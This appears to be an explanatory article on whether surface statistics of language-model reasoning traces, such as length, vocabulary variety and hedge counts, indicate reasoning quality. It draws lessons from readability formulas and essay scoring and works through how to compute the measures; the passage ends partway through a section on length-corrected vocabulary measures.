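# Surface Text Statistics as Evidence about the Quality of Machine Reasoning

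## What surface statistics are and what people infer from them

A surface statistic is a number, such as length, computed from the words of a text without judging their meaning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often write out a long piece of working before they answer. People have started to judge that working by surface statistics such as its length, the variety of its vocabulary, and how often it contains "wait" or "maybe".

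Suppose the median length of a model's written reasoning falls from 2,000 words to 600 over a few weeks, and its users conclude that the model now reasons less well. This example is hypothetical, but *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) covered a similar dispute in spring 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The users may be right, but several things can shorten a model's reasoning, and only some of them make its answers worse.

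### How a model comes to write a reasoning trace

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Developers train it on huge amounts of text until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

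A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which two systems answer a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One system answers "sugar cube" at once and then explains at some length why that fits. The other goes through the clues, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Both write plenty of words, but the first system's explanation comes after its answer and so cannot have improved it.

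Models write long traces mainly because of post-training, the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. The model attempts tasks, and developers reward correct or preferred answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run, in which the model made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between two set markers. Training then raised the probability of attempts that scored above the average for that question. The reward did not depend on length, but the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

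A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long trace before it answers. Training runs like DeepSeek's are probably one source of the intuition that longer traces mean better reasoning, since trace length and accuracy rose together. These runs can't show whether one caused the other, because the training also changed the model in other ways.

There is good reason to think that the trace helps produce the answer. The model reads each token it writes before writing the next, so the trace is both an output of the model and an input to the answer. A single run through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper bound of 11,662 elementary steps for the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length. By their formula, doubling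 the text adds only 20 steps. For a calculation that needs a longer sequence, the model has to write intermediate results in the trace and read them back.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this by erasing finished traces and making the models answer without them. On two sets of mathematics problems, the accuracy of open reasoning models fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar accident, in which a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning and Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive.

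The literature is divided on whether length alone helps. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), extra tokens help whatever they mean, because each one gives the model another pass through its layers. But a proof by He and colleagues shows that on tasks that need many dependent steps, replacing the trace with filler lowers accuracy to what a small, fixed number of passes could reach. Filler can't carry an intermediate result, though it may help on other tasks.

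### The usual statistics

Six statistics come up again and again in work on reasoning traces:

- **Length** is the number of words or tokens.
- **Type-token ratio** is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- **Lexical density** is the share of words that carry content (nouns, main verbs, adjectives, most adverbs) and not grammar.
- **Sentence length** is the average number of words per sentence.
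- **Hedge count** is how often the text expresses doubt, with words such as "maybe" or "perhaps".
- **Self-correction count** is how often the text takes back or reopens something it has just stated.

Most of these statistics have more than one formula, and the choice can change the result. A short trace shows what they measure: "Maybe the answer is nine. Wait, the answer is seven." It has ten words, seven of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.7. Its sentences average five words, and it contains one hedge and one self-correction. Swapping "nine" and "seven" changes the trace's answer but none of these numbers.

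He and colleagues ran a much larger version of that swap. Shuffling the sentences of a trace left the models' accuracy about the same, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the trace would have. Shuffling tokens changes neither how many there are nor how many different ones there are, so two texts can match exactly on length and variety even though only one helps the models answer correctly.

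Even counting particular words requires a judgment about what they indicate. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, counted "wait" as a hedge and only phrases like "scratch that" as self-correction. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, took "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that the model was reconsidering. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) counts words such as "may" and "possibly" as hedges. So a model that starts to write "wait" more often would appear more doubtful by Wang's list and more prone to reconsider by the second, but may appear unchanged by the third.

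Experience with people is an unreliable guide to what these numbers should look like for models. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared model-written reasoning with transcripts of students thinking aloud. The models' texts were much longer, with more elaborate sentences and slightly less varied vocabulary. The students' reasoning was fragmented and exploratory, as expected of beginners. These models normally write long, smooth prose, so a reader who takes it as a sign of care is applying a human standard.

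### Five claims that one number may have to support

The users who saw traces shrink from 2,000 words to 600 ran several claims together. A difference in length, or in any other surface statistic, might serve as evidence for any of these:

1. The model generated more text.
2. The problem was harder for it.
3. The answer is more likely right.
4. The model used a different method.
5. The extra text caused the better answer.

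Each has a mirror image for a trace that got shorter, and each needs its own evidence.

A word count is enough to measure the amount of text, provided it covers the whole trace and the traces being compared come from the same model. If the product had started to hide part of the trace, the 600 words would measure only the part displayed. An unannounced change of model could also change the count. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a model without reasoning training wrote traces of about 3,000 tokens, while the reasoning models wrote 15,000 to 29,000 on the same task.

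**Difficulty.** To infer difficulty from a trace, one needs a separate measure of difficulty. Wang used the time people took on a set of 400 visual puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces from five reasoning models. The relation was real but loose, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. The users in the example would therefore have to rule out a change in their own tasks. If they had moved from hard debugging to small edits, the median trace would probably have shrunk even with no change in the model. Running one fixed set of tasks before and after would show whether the model had changed.

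**Correctness.** Testing whether longer traces are more likely to be correct requires graded answers, and the grades often contradict that assumption. When Wang compared attempts at the same visual puzzle, failed model attempts had longer traces than successful ones, while people took longer on successful attempts. A test of intuitive reasoning gave the same pattern. On a test of relational reasoning, the direction for models depended on how the analysis was set up. The data include only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so these comparisons are between different models, and one model's good and bad attempts might differ in another way.

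Results from other studies are also mixed. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median behind a right one, depending on the benchmark, though the two groups overlapped heavily. By contrast, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, most models scored a little better with longer traces, but the correlations stayed below 0.2. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) pooled 273 model-benchmark pairs and found a correlation of −0.147 between token length and accuracy. A drop to 600 words could therefore come with worse, equally good or better answers.

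Identifying a model's method requires reading what its reasoning steps do. Marjanović and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1 and found that it regularly defines the problem, breaks it down, and then goes over its solution repeatedly, often re-examining ground it has already covered. They call this habit rumination. A response could be 1,400 words shorter because the model ruminated less, which would leave its method much the same, or because it stopped checking its work altogether, which would be a serious change.

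Kim and Yang tried to automate this kind of reading. They trained a classifier to label each sentence by its role in an argument, such as claim, evidence or expression of doubt, and then scored the sequence of labels. This score reflects method more closely than a word count does, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.741, far higher than that of length. But they decided which sequences count as good partly by trying out variants, which may have inflated the correlation. They also acknowledge that the score doesn't detect when a well-built argument starts from a false premise.

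Observation alone can't show whether writing more text causes a model to answer better. Testing this requires changing the amount of text, holding the model and the tasks fixed, and grading the answers. Wang cites an experiment of this sort by Vankov and colleagues (2026), in which more reasoning effort made little difference to accuracy on five of six tasks. Anthropic reported that a lower effort setting did slightly worse in its internal tests. Marjanović and colleagues found that each problem had a best range of lengths, beyond which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell substantially. Erasing the trace altogether, as He and colleagues did, shows that the models need some of what is in it, but not whether 2,000 words are better than 600, which may well vary from task to task.

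### Measuring how well a statistic separates right from wrong answers

Studies of correctness usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Take five answers, three right and two wrong. The traces behind the right answers have 400, 600 and 1,500 words, and those behind the wrong answers have 900 and 2,000. Let the score be shortness, so that a shorter trace ranks higher. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The 400-word and 600-word traces are shorter than both wrong ones, which gives four correctly ranked pairs. The 1,500-word trace is shorter than the 2,000-word one but longer than the 900-word one, which gives one more success and one failure. Five pairs out of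 six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In symbols, with no ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of right–wrong pairs in the correct order}}{N_{\text{right}} \times N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If the score had been length, with longer traces ranked higher, the same five answers would have given 1/6. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but ranks answers in the wrong direction. The 0.83 is not the share of correct answers, which is 60% in this example. If both wrong answers came from one hard problem, the 0.83 might reflect only that problem's difficulty and be no help in choosing which of several attempts at it to trust.

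Reported AUROCs vary widely. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64.0% of the time, against 40.2% for the rest), but three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Word features did little better on medical and science questions in *CoRA* (2026), where many values lay between 0.50 and 0.60. Length can do far better, reaching 0.965 on one mathematics benchmark in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), but its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, depending on the model, on material unlike that used to fit it.

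People can be evaluated in the same way, with their confidence in an answer as the score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, the participants' AUROC was about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. When the researchers varied the length of the explanations, longer ones made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

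Those were explanations of an answer already given, so the result may not carry over fully to reasoning traces, but it does suggest that users would react to a drop from 2,000 words to 600 even if the answers stayed as good. A shorter trace also means a shorter wait, which might add to the effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), every answer came from the same model, yet people rated them higher after a wait of about nine seconds than after two or twenty.

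Someone judging a claim about shrinking traces should first establish whether the statistic is meant to predict wrong answers or to explain them, since prediction requires much less evidence. They should then compute the statistic correctly, separate the effect of problem difficulty from that of attempt length, and test the statistic against graded answers. If a pattern remains, they should check whether training changed the length of the traces or rewarded the feature being counted. The last and most demanding check is to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

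## Deciding whether the statistic should predict or explain: readability formulas and essay scoring

A surface statistic can predict how good a text is without being what makes it good. For much of the twentieth century, schools, armed forces and regulators estimated how hard a text was from the length of its words and sentences, and from the 1960s computers graded student essays using similar counts. These scores worked tolerably on texts that people had written for some other purpose, but much worse on texts that somebody had changed to move the score. A claim that a model reasons worse because its traces got shorter can fail for the same reason.

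### Scoring a passage by hand

A readability formula is an equation that estimates, from a few counts, how difficult readers will find a text. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known one, Reading Ease, in 1948. George Klare, a psychologist at Ohio University and a leading expert on these formulas, gave it in a keynote speech that Curran (1980) printed in *Tri-Service Literacy and Readability*:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 0.846 \times (\text{syllables per 100 words}) - 1.015 \times (\text{words per sentence})$$

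A higher score means an easier text. For the US Navy, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, refitted the equation so that it gives an American school grade directly. This version is now called Flesch-Kincaid:

$$\text{Grade level} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Take this sentence, invented for the purpose:

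> The pump stopped because the filter clogged, so the engineer closed the valve before the tank could overflow.

It has 18 words and 25 syllables, which makes 138.9 syllables per 100 words.

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 0.846 \times 138.9 - 1.015 \times 18 \approx 71.1$$

$$\text{Grade level} = 0.39 \times 18 + 11.8 \times \frac{25}{18} - 15.59 \approx 7.8$$

Now cut the sentence at "because", "so" and "before", and drop those three words:

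> The pump stopped. The filter clogged. The engineer closed the valve. The tank could overflow.

That leaves 15 words and 20 syllables in four sentences, or 3.75 words per sentence and 133.3 syllables per 100 words.

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 0.846 \times 133.3 - 1.015 \times 3.75 \approx 90.2$$

$$\text{Grade level} = 0.39 \times 3.75 + 11.8 \times \frac{20}{15} - 15.59 \approx 1.6$$

The text's reading level has dropped from nearly eighth grade to first or second grade, and shorter sentences account for 5.6 grades of the 6.2-grade drop. But the reader can no longer tell why the pump stopped. The clog might have stopped it, or the pump might have stopped first and let the filter clog. The ending is worse, because it now sounds as if closing the valve put the tank at risk.

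*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes an experiment by Irwin and Pulver on causal relations that could run in either direction. Fifth- and eighth-graders understood these relations better when the text contained an explicit conjunction, even though the conjunction made the sentences longer.

Real adaptations have made the same kind of cut. Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, cite a school text in which a burned tree heals its wounds "by growing new bark". The adapted version put the new bark in a separate sentence, so readers had to infer that the bark was how the tree healed. Simplifying vocabulary can also make a text less precise. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985), in *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*, imagine a biology author who must lower a chapter's grade level and ends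 up writing that a cell consists of "living stuff".

Kincaid and colleagues acknowledged that a writer can easily manipulate a formula that counts sentence length by cutting sentences in two, and that word length is harder to manipulate mechanically. They kept sentence length anyway because it improved the predictions.

### How well the formulas predicted comprehension

To fit their equations, Kincaid and colleagues gave 531 Navy trainees a standard reading test and a cloze test, in which readers fill in words missing from a text. Each trainee got nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals, with every fifth word removed. The researchers assigned each passage the school grade at which half the readers at that level could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. Then they looked for the equation that best reproduced those grades from counts of words and sentences.

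In one of their equations, the share of one-syllable words explained 41.6% of the variation in difficulty by itself and 57.6% together with sentence length. This is quite good for two counts that ignore meaning, though the researchers measured it on the same 18 passages they used to fit the equation. A fit like this still allows large errors on single passages. The trainees' results showed that a passage about when to salute suited readers at grade 5.8, but the refitted Flesch formula put it at 9.3. A passage on how rope is made needed readers at grade 16.1, but the formula put it at 11.8.

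Klare cited stronger results for a formula by Coleman that used only the percentage of one-syllable words and the number of sentences per 100 words. It correlated at 0.898 with cloze scores, and at 0.88 when Szalay checked it on new data. Adding counts of pronouns and prepositions raised the first correlation only to 0.910. Klare concluded that there was little practical reason to keep looking for better counts.

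But correlations like these depend heavily on what a study compares. If it mixes primers with college textbooks, almost any sensible count will separate them. Anderson and Davison cite a study by Bormuth, which covered texts of very different difficulty and found that text features explained 80% to 85% of the variation in readers' scores. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated the study with seventh-graders and texts suited to them, the figure fell to between 20% and 40%. Anderson and Davison also object that researchers usually averaged the scores of a whole grade before fitting a formula, which hides the differences between individual readers. They guess, without giving a calculation, that the best formulas would explain perhaps 10% of the variation in individual scores.

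The choice of comprehension test matters too. Entin and Klare gave college freshmen seven passages, and Reading Ease correlated at 0.68 and 0.74 with the cloze scores of two groups. With multiple-choice scores on the same passages, the correlations were −0.11 and 0.01. Some of the multiple-choice questions could be answered without reading the passage. After the researchers subtracted what a separate group could answer from prior knowledge, the correlations rose to 0.41 and 0.44. The formula may therefore have looked useless partly because the test was poor, and a surface statistic validated against graded model answers could look useless for the same reason.

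Other findings suggest that one equation can't work for every kind of text. Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues (2022) found that the relation between sentence length and comprehension changed with the school subject and the grade. Bruce and colleagues report a study by Lockman in which 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of test instructions were. The ratings had a correlation of −0.65 with Reading Ease, so the cadets tended to find instructions more understandable when the formula scored them as harder. Different formulas can also give different results for the same text. Armbruster and colleagues ran four popular ones on a single passage from a sixth-grade science book and got grades from 3.1 to 7.

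### What happened when people rewrote the texts

Because the formulas were easy to apply and predicted fairly well, officials began to use them as standards for writers. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) reports that by 1979, two thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents had specified a readability score. Military specifications for manuals increasingly did the same. Duffy and U'Ren, who worked for the Navy, tested whether meeting such a standard helps the reader. Other writers usually cite the journal version of their work, Duffy and Kabance (1982).

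They took eight passages from a standard reading test and made three new versions of each. The first replaced rarer words with common ones, which changed 26% of the content words and lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 11.5 to 10.1. The second used only simple sentences, which cut the average sentence from 21.3 words to 9.8 and the grade to 7.3. The third combined both changes and had an average grade of 5.5. They then tested 1,169 Navy recruits in four experiments.

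| Experiment | Recruits | Task | Main benefit of a simpler text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | See the questions, read the passage, then answer | Simpler words: 63.3% correct, up from 60.0% |
| 2 | 571 | Answer against the clock with the passage in view | Simpler words, weak readers only: 30.7% correct, up from 26.0% |
| 3 | 124 | Fill in every fifth word | Both changes together: 1.5 percentage points, not significant |
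| 4 | 244 | Read the passage, then answer unseen questions from memory | Simpler words, weak readers only: a 13% gain |

Duffy and U'Ren considered only one gain large enough to matter in practice. It occurred in experiment 4 and came from the change that had moved the readability score least. Shortening the sentences had moved the score far more but produced no significant benefit in any of the four experiments. In experiment 1, weak readers did slightly worse on the fully simplified passages than on the originals, even though the simplified passages scored six grades easier.

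Duffy and U'Ren also reanalyzed the data from experiments 1 and 4, comparing different passages within the same version. On the original passages, grade level and comprehension had correlations of −0.70 and −0.57, so recruits did worse on passages with a higher grade level. The correlations were stronger on the fully simplified passages, at −0.77 and −0.84, and weak only where the words alone had been changed. Each correlation is based on just eight passages, so its exact size means little. Still, with the same readers and questions, the formula predicted comprehension well across passages, while lowering every passage's grade level barely improved comprehension.

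Duffy and U'Ren's explanation is that conscientious writers use plain words and short sentences, but also organize their material well, give examples and mark transitions. These habits tend to occur together in ordinary texts, so short sentences are a sign of the others. A reviser who only shortens the sentences adds that sign without improving the organization, examples or transitions.

Davison and Kantor (1982) reached a similar view by comparing four texts written mainly for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers. They examined what the adaptors had changed and why but, unlike the Navy research, did not measure comprehension. In their judgment, splitting complex sentences and replacing words sometimes made a text harder to understand, and the adaptations worked best when the adaptor wrote conscientiously rather than trying to hit a level set by a formula.

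A text can also improve while its readability score gets worse. Anderson and Davison describe how Beck and colleagues revised two stories for third-graders by clearing up vague pronouns and explaining how the parts fitted together. The revisions raised the grade level by one, but both stronger and weaker readers remembered more of the central events. Charrow and Charrow revised jury instructions in two ways. Using simpler words and shorter sentences didn't help people recall the instructions, and sometimes they recalled less. People recalled more when the revisions brought out the important points and matched the sentence structure to them, though the readability level stayed about the same.

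Bruce and colleagues listed the conditions under which a readability formula can be valid, but ran no experiment. One condition is "Text is honestly written," meaning that the author was trying to communicate something and wasn't trying to satisfy the formula. They thought that nearly every practical use of the formulas broke at least one of the conditions.

### Klare's reply

Klare had already made much the same distinction, between predicting how readable a text is and producing readable text. For prediction, a count needs only to be easy to make and to correlate with comprehension, and a correlational study is enough to test it. A writer who wants to produce readable text needs to know what causes comprehension, and that takes experiments. On this view, the formulas worked for prediction, and the trouble came from people who used them as rules for writing. Anderson and Davison agree that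 Klare and Jeanne Chall, another leading readability scholar, had given clear warnings, which textbook publishers and buyers ignored.

Klare also collected 36 experiments in which researchers had changed a text's readability and measured comprehension. Nineteen found a significant effect, six had mixed results and eleven found none. All eleven null results were in unpublished theses and dissertations, and none were among the nine published studies, so someone who read only the journals would have been far too confident that rewriting improves comprehension.

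Even so, a record of 19 out of 36 is too good to dismiss, and Klare thought he could explain why rewriting worked in some cases and failed in others. He pointed to an experiment by Fass and Schumacher, in which 160 college freshmen read either an easier or a harder version of a text about enzymes. Half the students were told that the five best scores would earn five dollars each. Without the prize, students who read the easier version answered about two more of the 15 questions correctly, but the difference was no longer significant when the prize was offered. Klare argued that motivated readers with plenty of time can work through difficult prose.

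Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments to create what were, by Klare's account, ideal conditions for simpler text to help. Their recruits had little motivation and didn't know the topics, and the second experiment put them under heavy time pressure. Simplifying the text still hardly helped. A defender could reasonably object that Duffy and U'Ren revised by rigid rules, with word lists and a ban on complex sentences, whereas Klare wanted writers to look for good short words, not just short ones. But that objection doesn't justify using a readability score as a target, because the score doesn't distinguish good short words from bad ones.

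The same issue now arises with software that simplifies text automatically. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) note in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* that researchers have recently compared other automatic scores for such software with human judgment, but have paid less attention to the role of readability measures.

### Grading essays from stand-ins

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, faced this problem from the start of Project Essay Grade, the first serious attempt to grade essays by computer. In 1966 he introduced two terms for it. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a teacher cares about, such as good diction. A "prox" is something a computer can count that approximates the trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Page only needed a set of proxes that together reproduced teachers' grades, and he did not claim that uncommon words are good diction.

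An early trial used 272 essays by high-school students, each graded by at least four teachers. Page's program was as consistent as a single human judge, according to Education Week (1995). That is a modest standard, since the grades of two human judges correlate at only about 0.50 or 0.60, according to an article by Page and the researcher Nancy Peterson in the education journal *Phi Delta Kappan*, cited in an earlier Education Week report. Agreement with teachers was still the right test for a program meant to give schools a cheap estimate of the grade a teacher would give.

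Essay length is the most obvious prox. Longer essays tend to get higher grades from human readers, probably in part because students who know more about a topic have more to write. A program fitted to human grades will therefore give credit for length. This does little harm when students are only trying to write a good essay, but on a college admissions test they have a strong reason to find out what earns points.

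Les Perelman, a retired professor of writing at MIT, has made this point for years. His main targets include the grading software of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs large admissions tests. Diane Ravitch, an education historian who opposes machine grading, noted in *Should Computers Grade Student Essays* (2013) that the software could grade 16,000 essays in 20 seconds. In *Dumbest Idea of the Month* (2018), she summarized Perelman's argument that it gives high marks to long sentences, big words and long essays, and cannot tell truth from falsehood.

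In 2014 Perelman and a group of students built a program, the BABEL generator, to prove that automated graders could be fooled. It takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical nonsense full of long words. Commercial grading programs gave these essays high scores because they had the measurable surface features ("proxes"), even though they had none of the underlying qualities those features are meant to approximate ("trins").

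Researchers at ETS responded by developing a filter that flags BABEL's essays. The filter was sensible, but it only deals with one program's output. A student who pads a thin argument with long words writes nothing like BABEL, and could probably still raise their score that way. BABEL also does not refute Page's result, because his program had to predict the grades of students who were trying to write well. Its accuracy on their essays is weak evidence of how accurately it would grade text written to score highly.

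### Aiming at the number

The users whose traces shrank from 2,000 words to 600 are in much the same position as a teacher with a rewritten textbook. They want to know whether the quality changed along with the text. Even if longer traces from the old model were usually better, that correlation would not show whether the change made the traces worse. Similarly, the correlation across the Navy's original passages was real but did not show what effect rewriting would have.

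Anyone using a surface statistic of machine reasoning as evidence should therefore ask whether the inference would still hold if the writer were trying to produce a particular value. This matters even if the model has no intentions, because its developers may tell it to be brief or train it with a reward model (a program that scores answers) that happens to favor long ones. In either case, the length of a trace will change for reasons unrelated to how well the model solves the problem.

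Most surface statistics fail this test. A model can write "wait" without going back over anything, and it can lengthen a trace by repeating itself. These statistics can still be useful for prediction. If someone uses trace length only to choose which answers to check by hand, it just has to correlate with errors for the current model on the current tasks, and they need to recheck the correlation after every update. Showing that the model now reasons worse takes much more than that correlation. The share of new problems that the model gets right is far better evidence, because the main way to raise that share is to solve more of the problems.

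## Computing length, vocabulary variety and lexical density correctly

The obvious formulas for surface statistics often go wrong on reasoning traces. A word count may cover only a summary of the trace. The type-token ratio rises as a text gets shorter, even if the writer's vocabulary habits stay the same. Lexical density depends on software built for ordinary prose. Each problem has at least a partial fix.

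### Length in words, tokens and billed tokens

Most studies of reasoning traces measure length in tokens. The same text can have several token counts because different families of models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. For most kinds, including essays and code, the average number of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% between the highest and lowest tokenizers. For emoji and long strings of digits it differed by 100%, which matters when counting tokens in arithmetic.

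A common rule of thumb is that one token equals 0.75 words, so a 600-word trace would have 800 tokens. Roberts and colleagues tested this on the 10,000 most frequent English words. The tokenizers for Claude and Gemini averaged well above 0.75 words per token on the more common half of the list, while those for DeepSeek and Mistral averaged closer to 0.6 over the whole list. At 0.6 words per token, the same trace would have 1,000 tokens. For words drawn at random from a dictionary, the average was 0.35 to 0.45.

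Tokenizer differences matter less when the gap in token counts is large. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recounted all of one model's output on its benchmark with several mainstream tokenizers, and the counts differed by at most 10%. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26.3 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at nearly the same accuracy, which no choice of tokenizer could explain. But the choice of tokenizer could easily create or hide a 15% difference between two models. Using one tokenizer for all the texts, or counting characters instead, removes the problem.

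Even a correct count reflects both reasoning and writing style. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which uses data from mid-2025, compares two models on a competition problem about apple trees. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268, and the sample traces from both reach the right answer. The shorter traces omit unnecessary words and most formatting, and they recheck the result less often. Less rechecking is arguably a change in the reasoning, but omitting those words and formatting changes only the style.

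The visible text may be a summary written by a second model, because many providers hide the original trace. Nous Research detected this by dividing the number of visible characters by the number of billed tokens. Ordinary text has roughly three characters per token, and the open models in the comparison had 3 to 3.4. Google's Gemini models had about 1. OpenAI's models and most Claude models had about 0.3, and their visible text didn't get longer as the billed tokens increased. For those models, a count of visible words measured the summary and gave almost no information about the length of the trace.

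Billed tokens are the best substitute in such cases, though they include the final answer. Nous Research estimated the answer's tokens by dividing its length in characters by 3.1, then subtracted them from the total. If a response is billed at 5,000 tokens and its answer has 930 characters, the answer accounts for about 300 tokens and the hidden trace for about 4,700. Some providers also report a separate count of reasoning tokens, but Nous Research found it unreliable. For Claude models it covered only the summary, and for some others it was larger than the whole response. Providers may have changed their practices since 2025, so the check is worth repeating on current data. In the dispute over Claude Code, users also tried to estimate hidden length from a signature field attached to each response.

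The users whose traces shrank from 2,000 words to 600 can first check whether the number of visible characters per billed token fell by the same proportion. If it did, the provider has probably started to summarize the traces, and the model may be writing as much as before.

### Averages and unfinished runs

Most reasoning traces are usually moderate in length, but a few are enormous, and those few can dominate the mean. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off generated 870,000 tokens on the IFBench benchmark, compared with 48,000 with reasoning turned on. The researchers suspected a malfunction, such as an endless loop, and left the pair out of their averages. That was reasonable, and they disclosed it, so readers can judge the decision.

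Token limits distort the mean in the opposite direction. Suppose five runs would have used 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 12,000 and 30,000 tokens if left to finish. Their mean is 10,400 and their median is 5,000. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the last two runs stop early and the mean falls to 5,200, but the median is still 5,000 because fewer than half of the runs hit the limit. Throwing out the unfinished runs is worse because it lowers the mean to 3,333 and the median to 3,000.

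Nous Research avoided the problem by choosing questions that the models could finish within 30,000 tokens. This excluded harder competition problems, so its results apply to fairly easy questions. To keep questions with the longest responses from dominating the average, it also first divided each model's token count on a question by that of the closed models that used the fewest tokens.

The right count depends on what someone wants to know:

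| Question | What to count | How to summarize it |
|---|---|---|
| Does one model now write longer traces? | Tokens or words in the full trace | Median, with the share of runs that hit the limit |
| Does one model write more than another? | Characters, or tokens from a single tokenizer | Median on the same tasks |
| Did a hidden trace get longer? | Billed tokens minus an estimate for the answer | Median |
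| What did the runs cost? | Billed tokens | Mean, because the mean times the number of runs gives the total |
| How much does a user have to read? | Visible words | Median |

### Why the type-token ratio falls as a text grows

A writer uses many new words at the start of a text and fewer later on, because more and more of the words have already occurred. Heaps' law describes this pattern. If a text has $n$ words and $V$ different words, then approximately

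$$V = K n^b$$

where $K$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the kind of text, and $b$ is between 0 and 1. The type-token ratio (TTR) is $V$ divided by $n$, so

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{K n^b}{n} = K n^{b-1}$$

Since $b$ is less than 1, the exponent is negative and the ratio falls as the text gets longer. With $K = 10$ and $b = 0.6$, a text of 1,000 words has about 631 different words and a ratio of 0.63. A text of 4,000 words has about 1,450 different words and a ratio of 0.36. The constants are the same for both texts, so the writer's vocabulary habits have not changed.

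With the same constants, a 2,000-word trace has a ratio of 0.48 and a 600-word trace has a ratio of 0.77. The difference comes only from length, but someone who compared the two could conclude that the model's vocabulary had become much richer.

Heaps' law is only an approximation, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. With these constants, the law predicts more distinct words than total words for any text shorter than about 316 words, which is impossible.

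Some older corrections for text length don't remove its effect. Guiraud's index divides the number of different words by the square root of the text's length. Under Heaps' law this gives $K n^{b-0.5}$, which stays constant only if $b$ is exactly 0.5. With $b = 0.6$, the index rises from 20.0 at 1,000 words to 22.9 at 4,000, so the longer text now appears to have the richer vocabulary.

Another option is to cut every trace to the length of the shortest. This removes the effect, but it compares the whole of a short trace with only the opening of a long one. If a model tends to set up the problem first and recheck its work later, the cut removes most of the rechecking.

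### Three measures that correct for length

**MATTR**, the moving-average type-token ratio, uses a window of fixed size. Compute the ratio for the first $w$ words, move the window along by one word, compute it again, and continue to the end of the text. Then average the results. For a text of $N$ words in which the window at position $i$ contains $V_i$ different words,

$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{w\,(N-w+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N-w+1} V_i$$

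Take the ten-word trace from earlier: "Maybe the answer is nine. Wait, the answer is seven." With a window of six words there are five positions:

| Window | Different words |
|---|---|
| maybe the answer is nine wait | 6 |
| the answer is nine wait the | 5 |
| answer is nine wait the answer | 5 |
| is nine wait the answer is | 5 |
| nine wait the answer is seven | 6 |

The counts add up to 27, and 27 divided by 6 × 5 is 0.9. With a window of five words, the result is 1, because each repeated word comes five places after its first use and no window contains both. With a window of ten, MATTR equals the ordinary ratio of 0.7. A MATTR reported without its window size is therefore hard to interpret.

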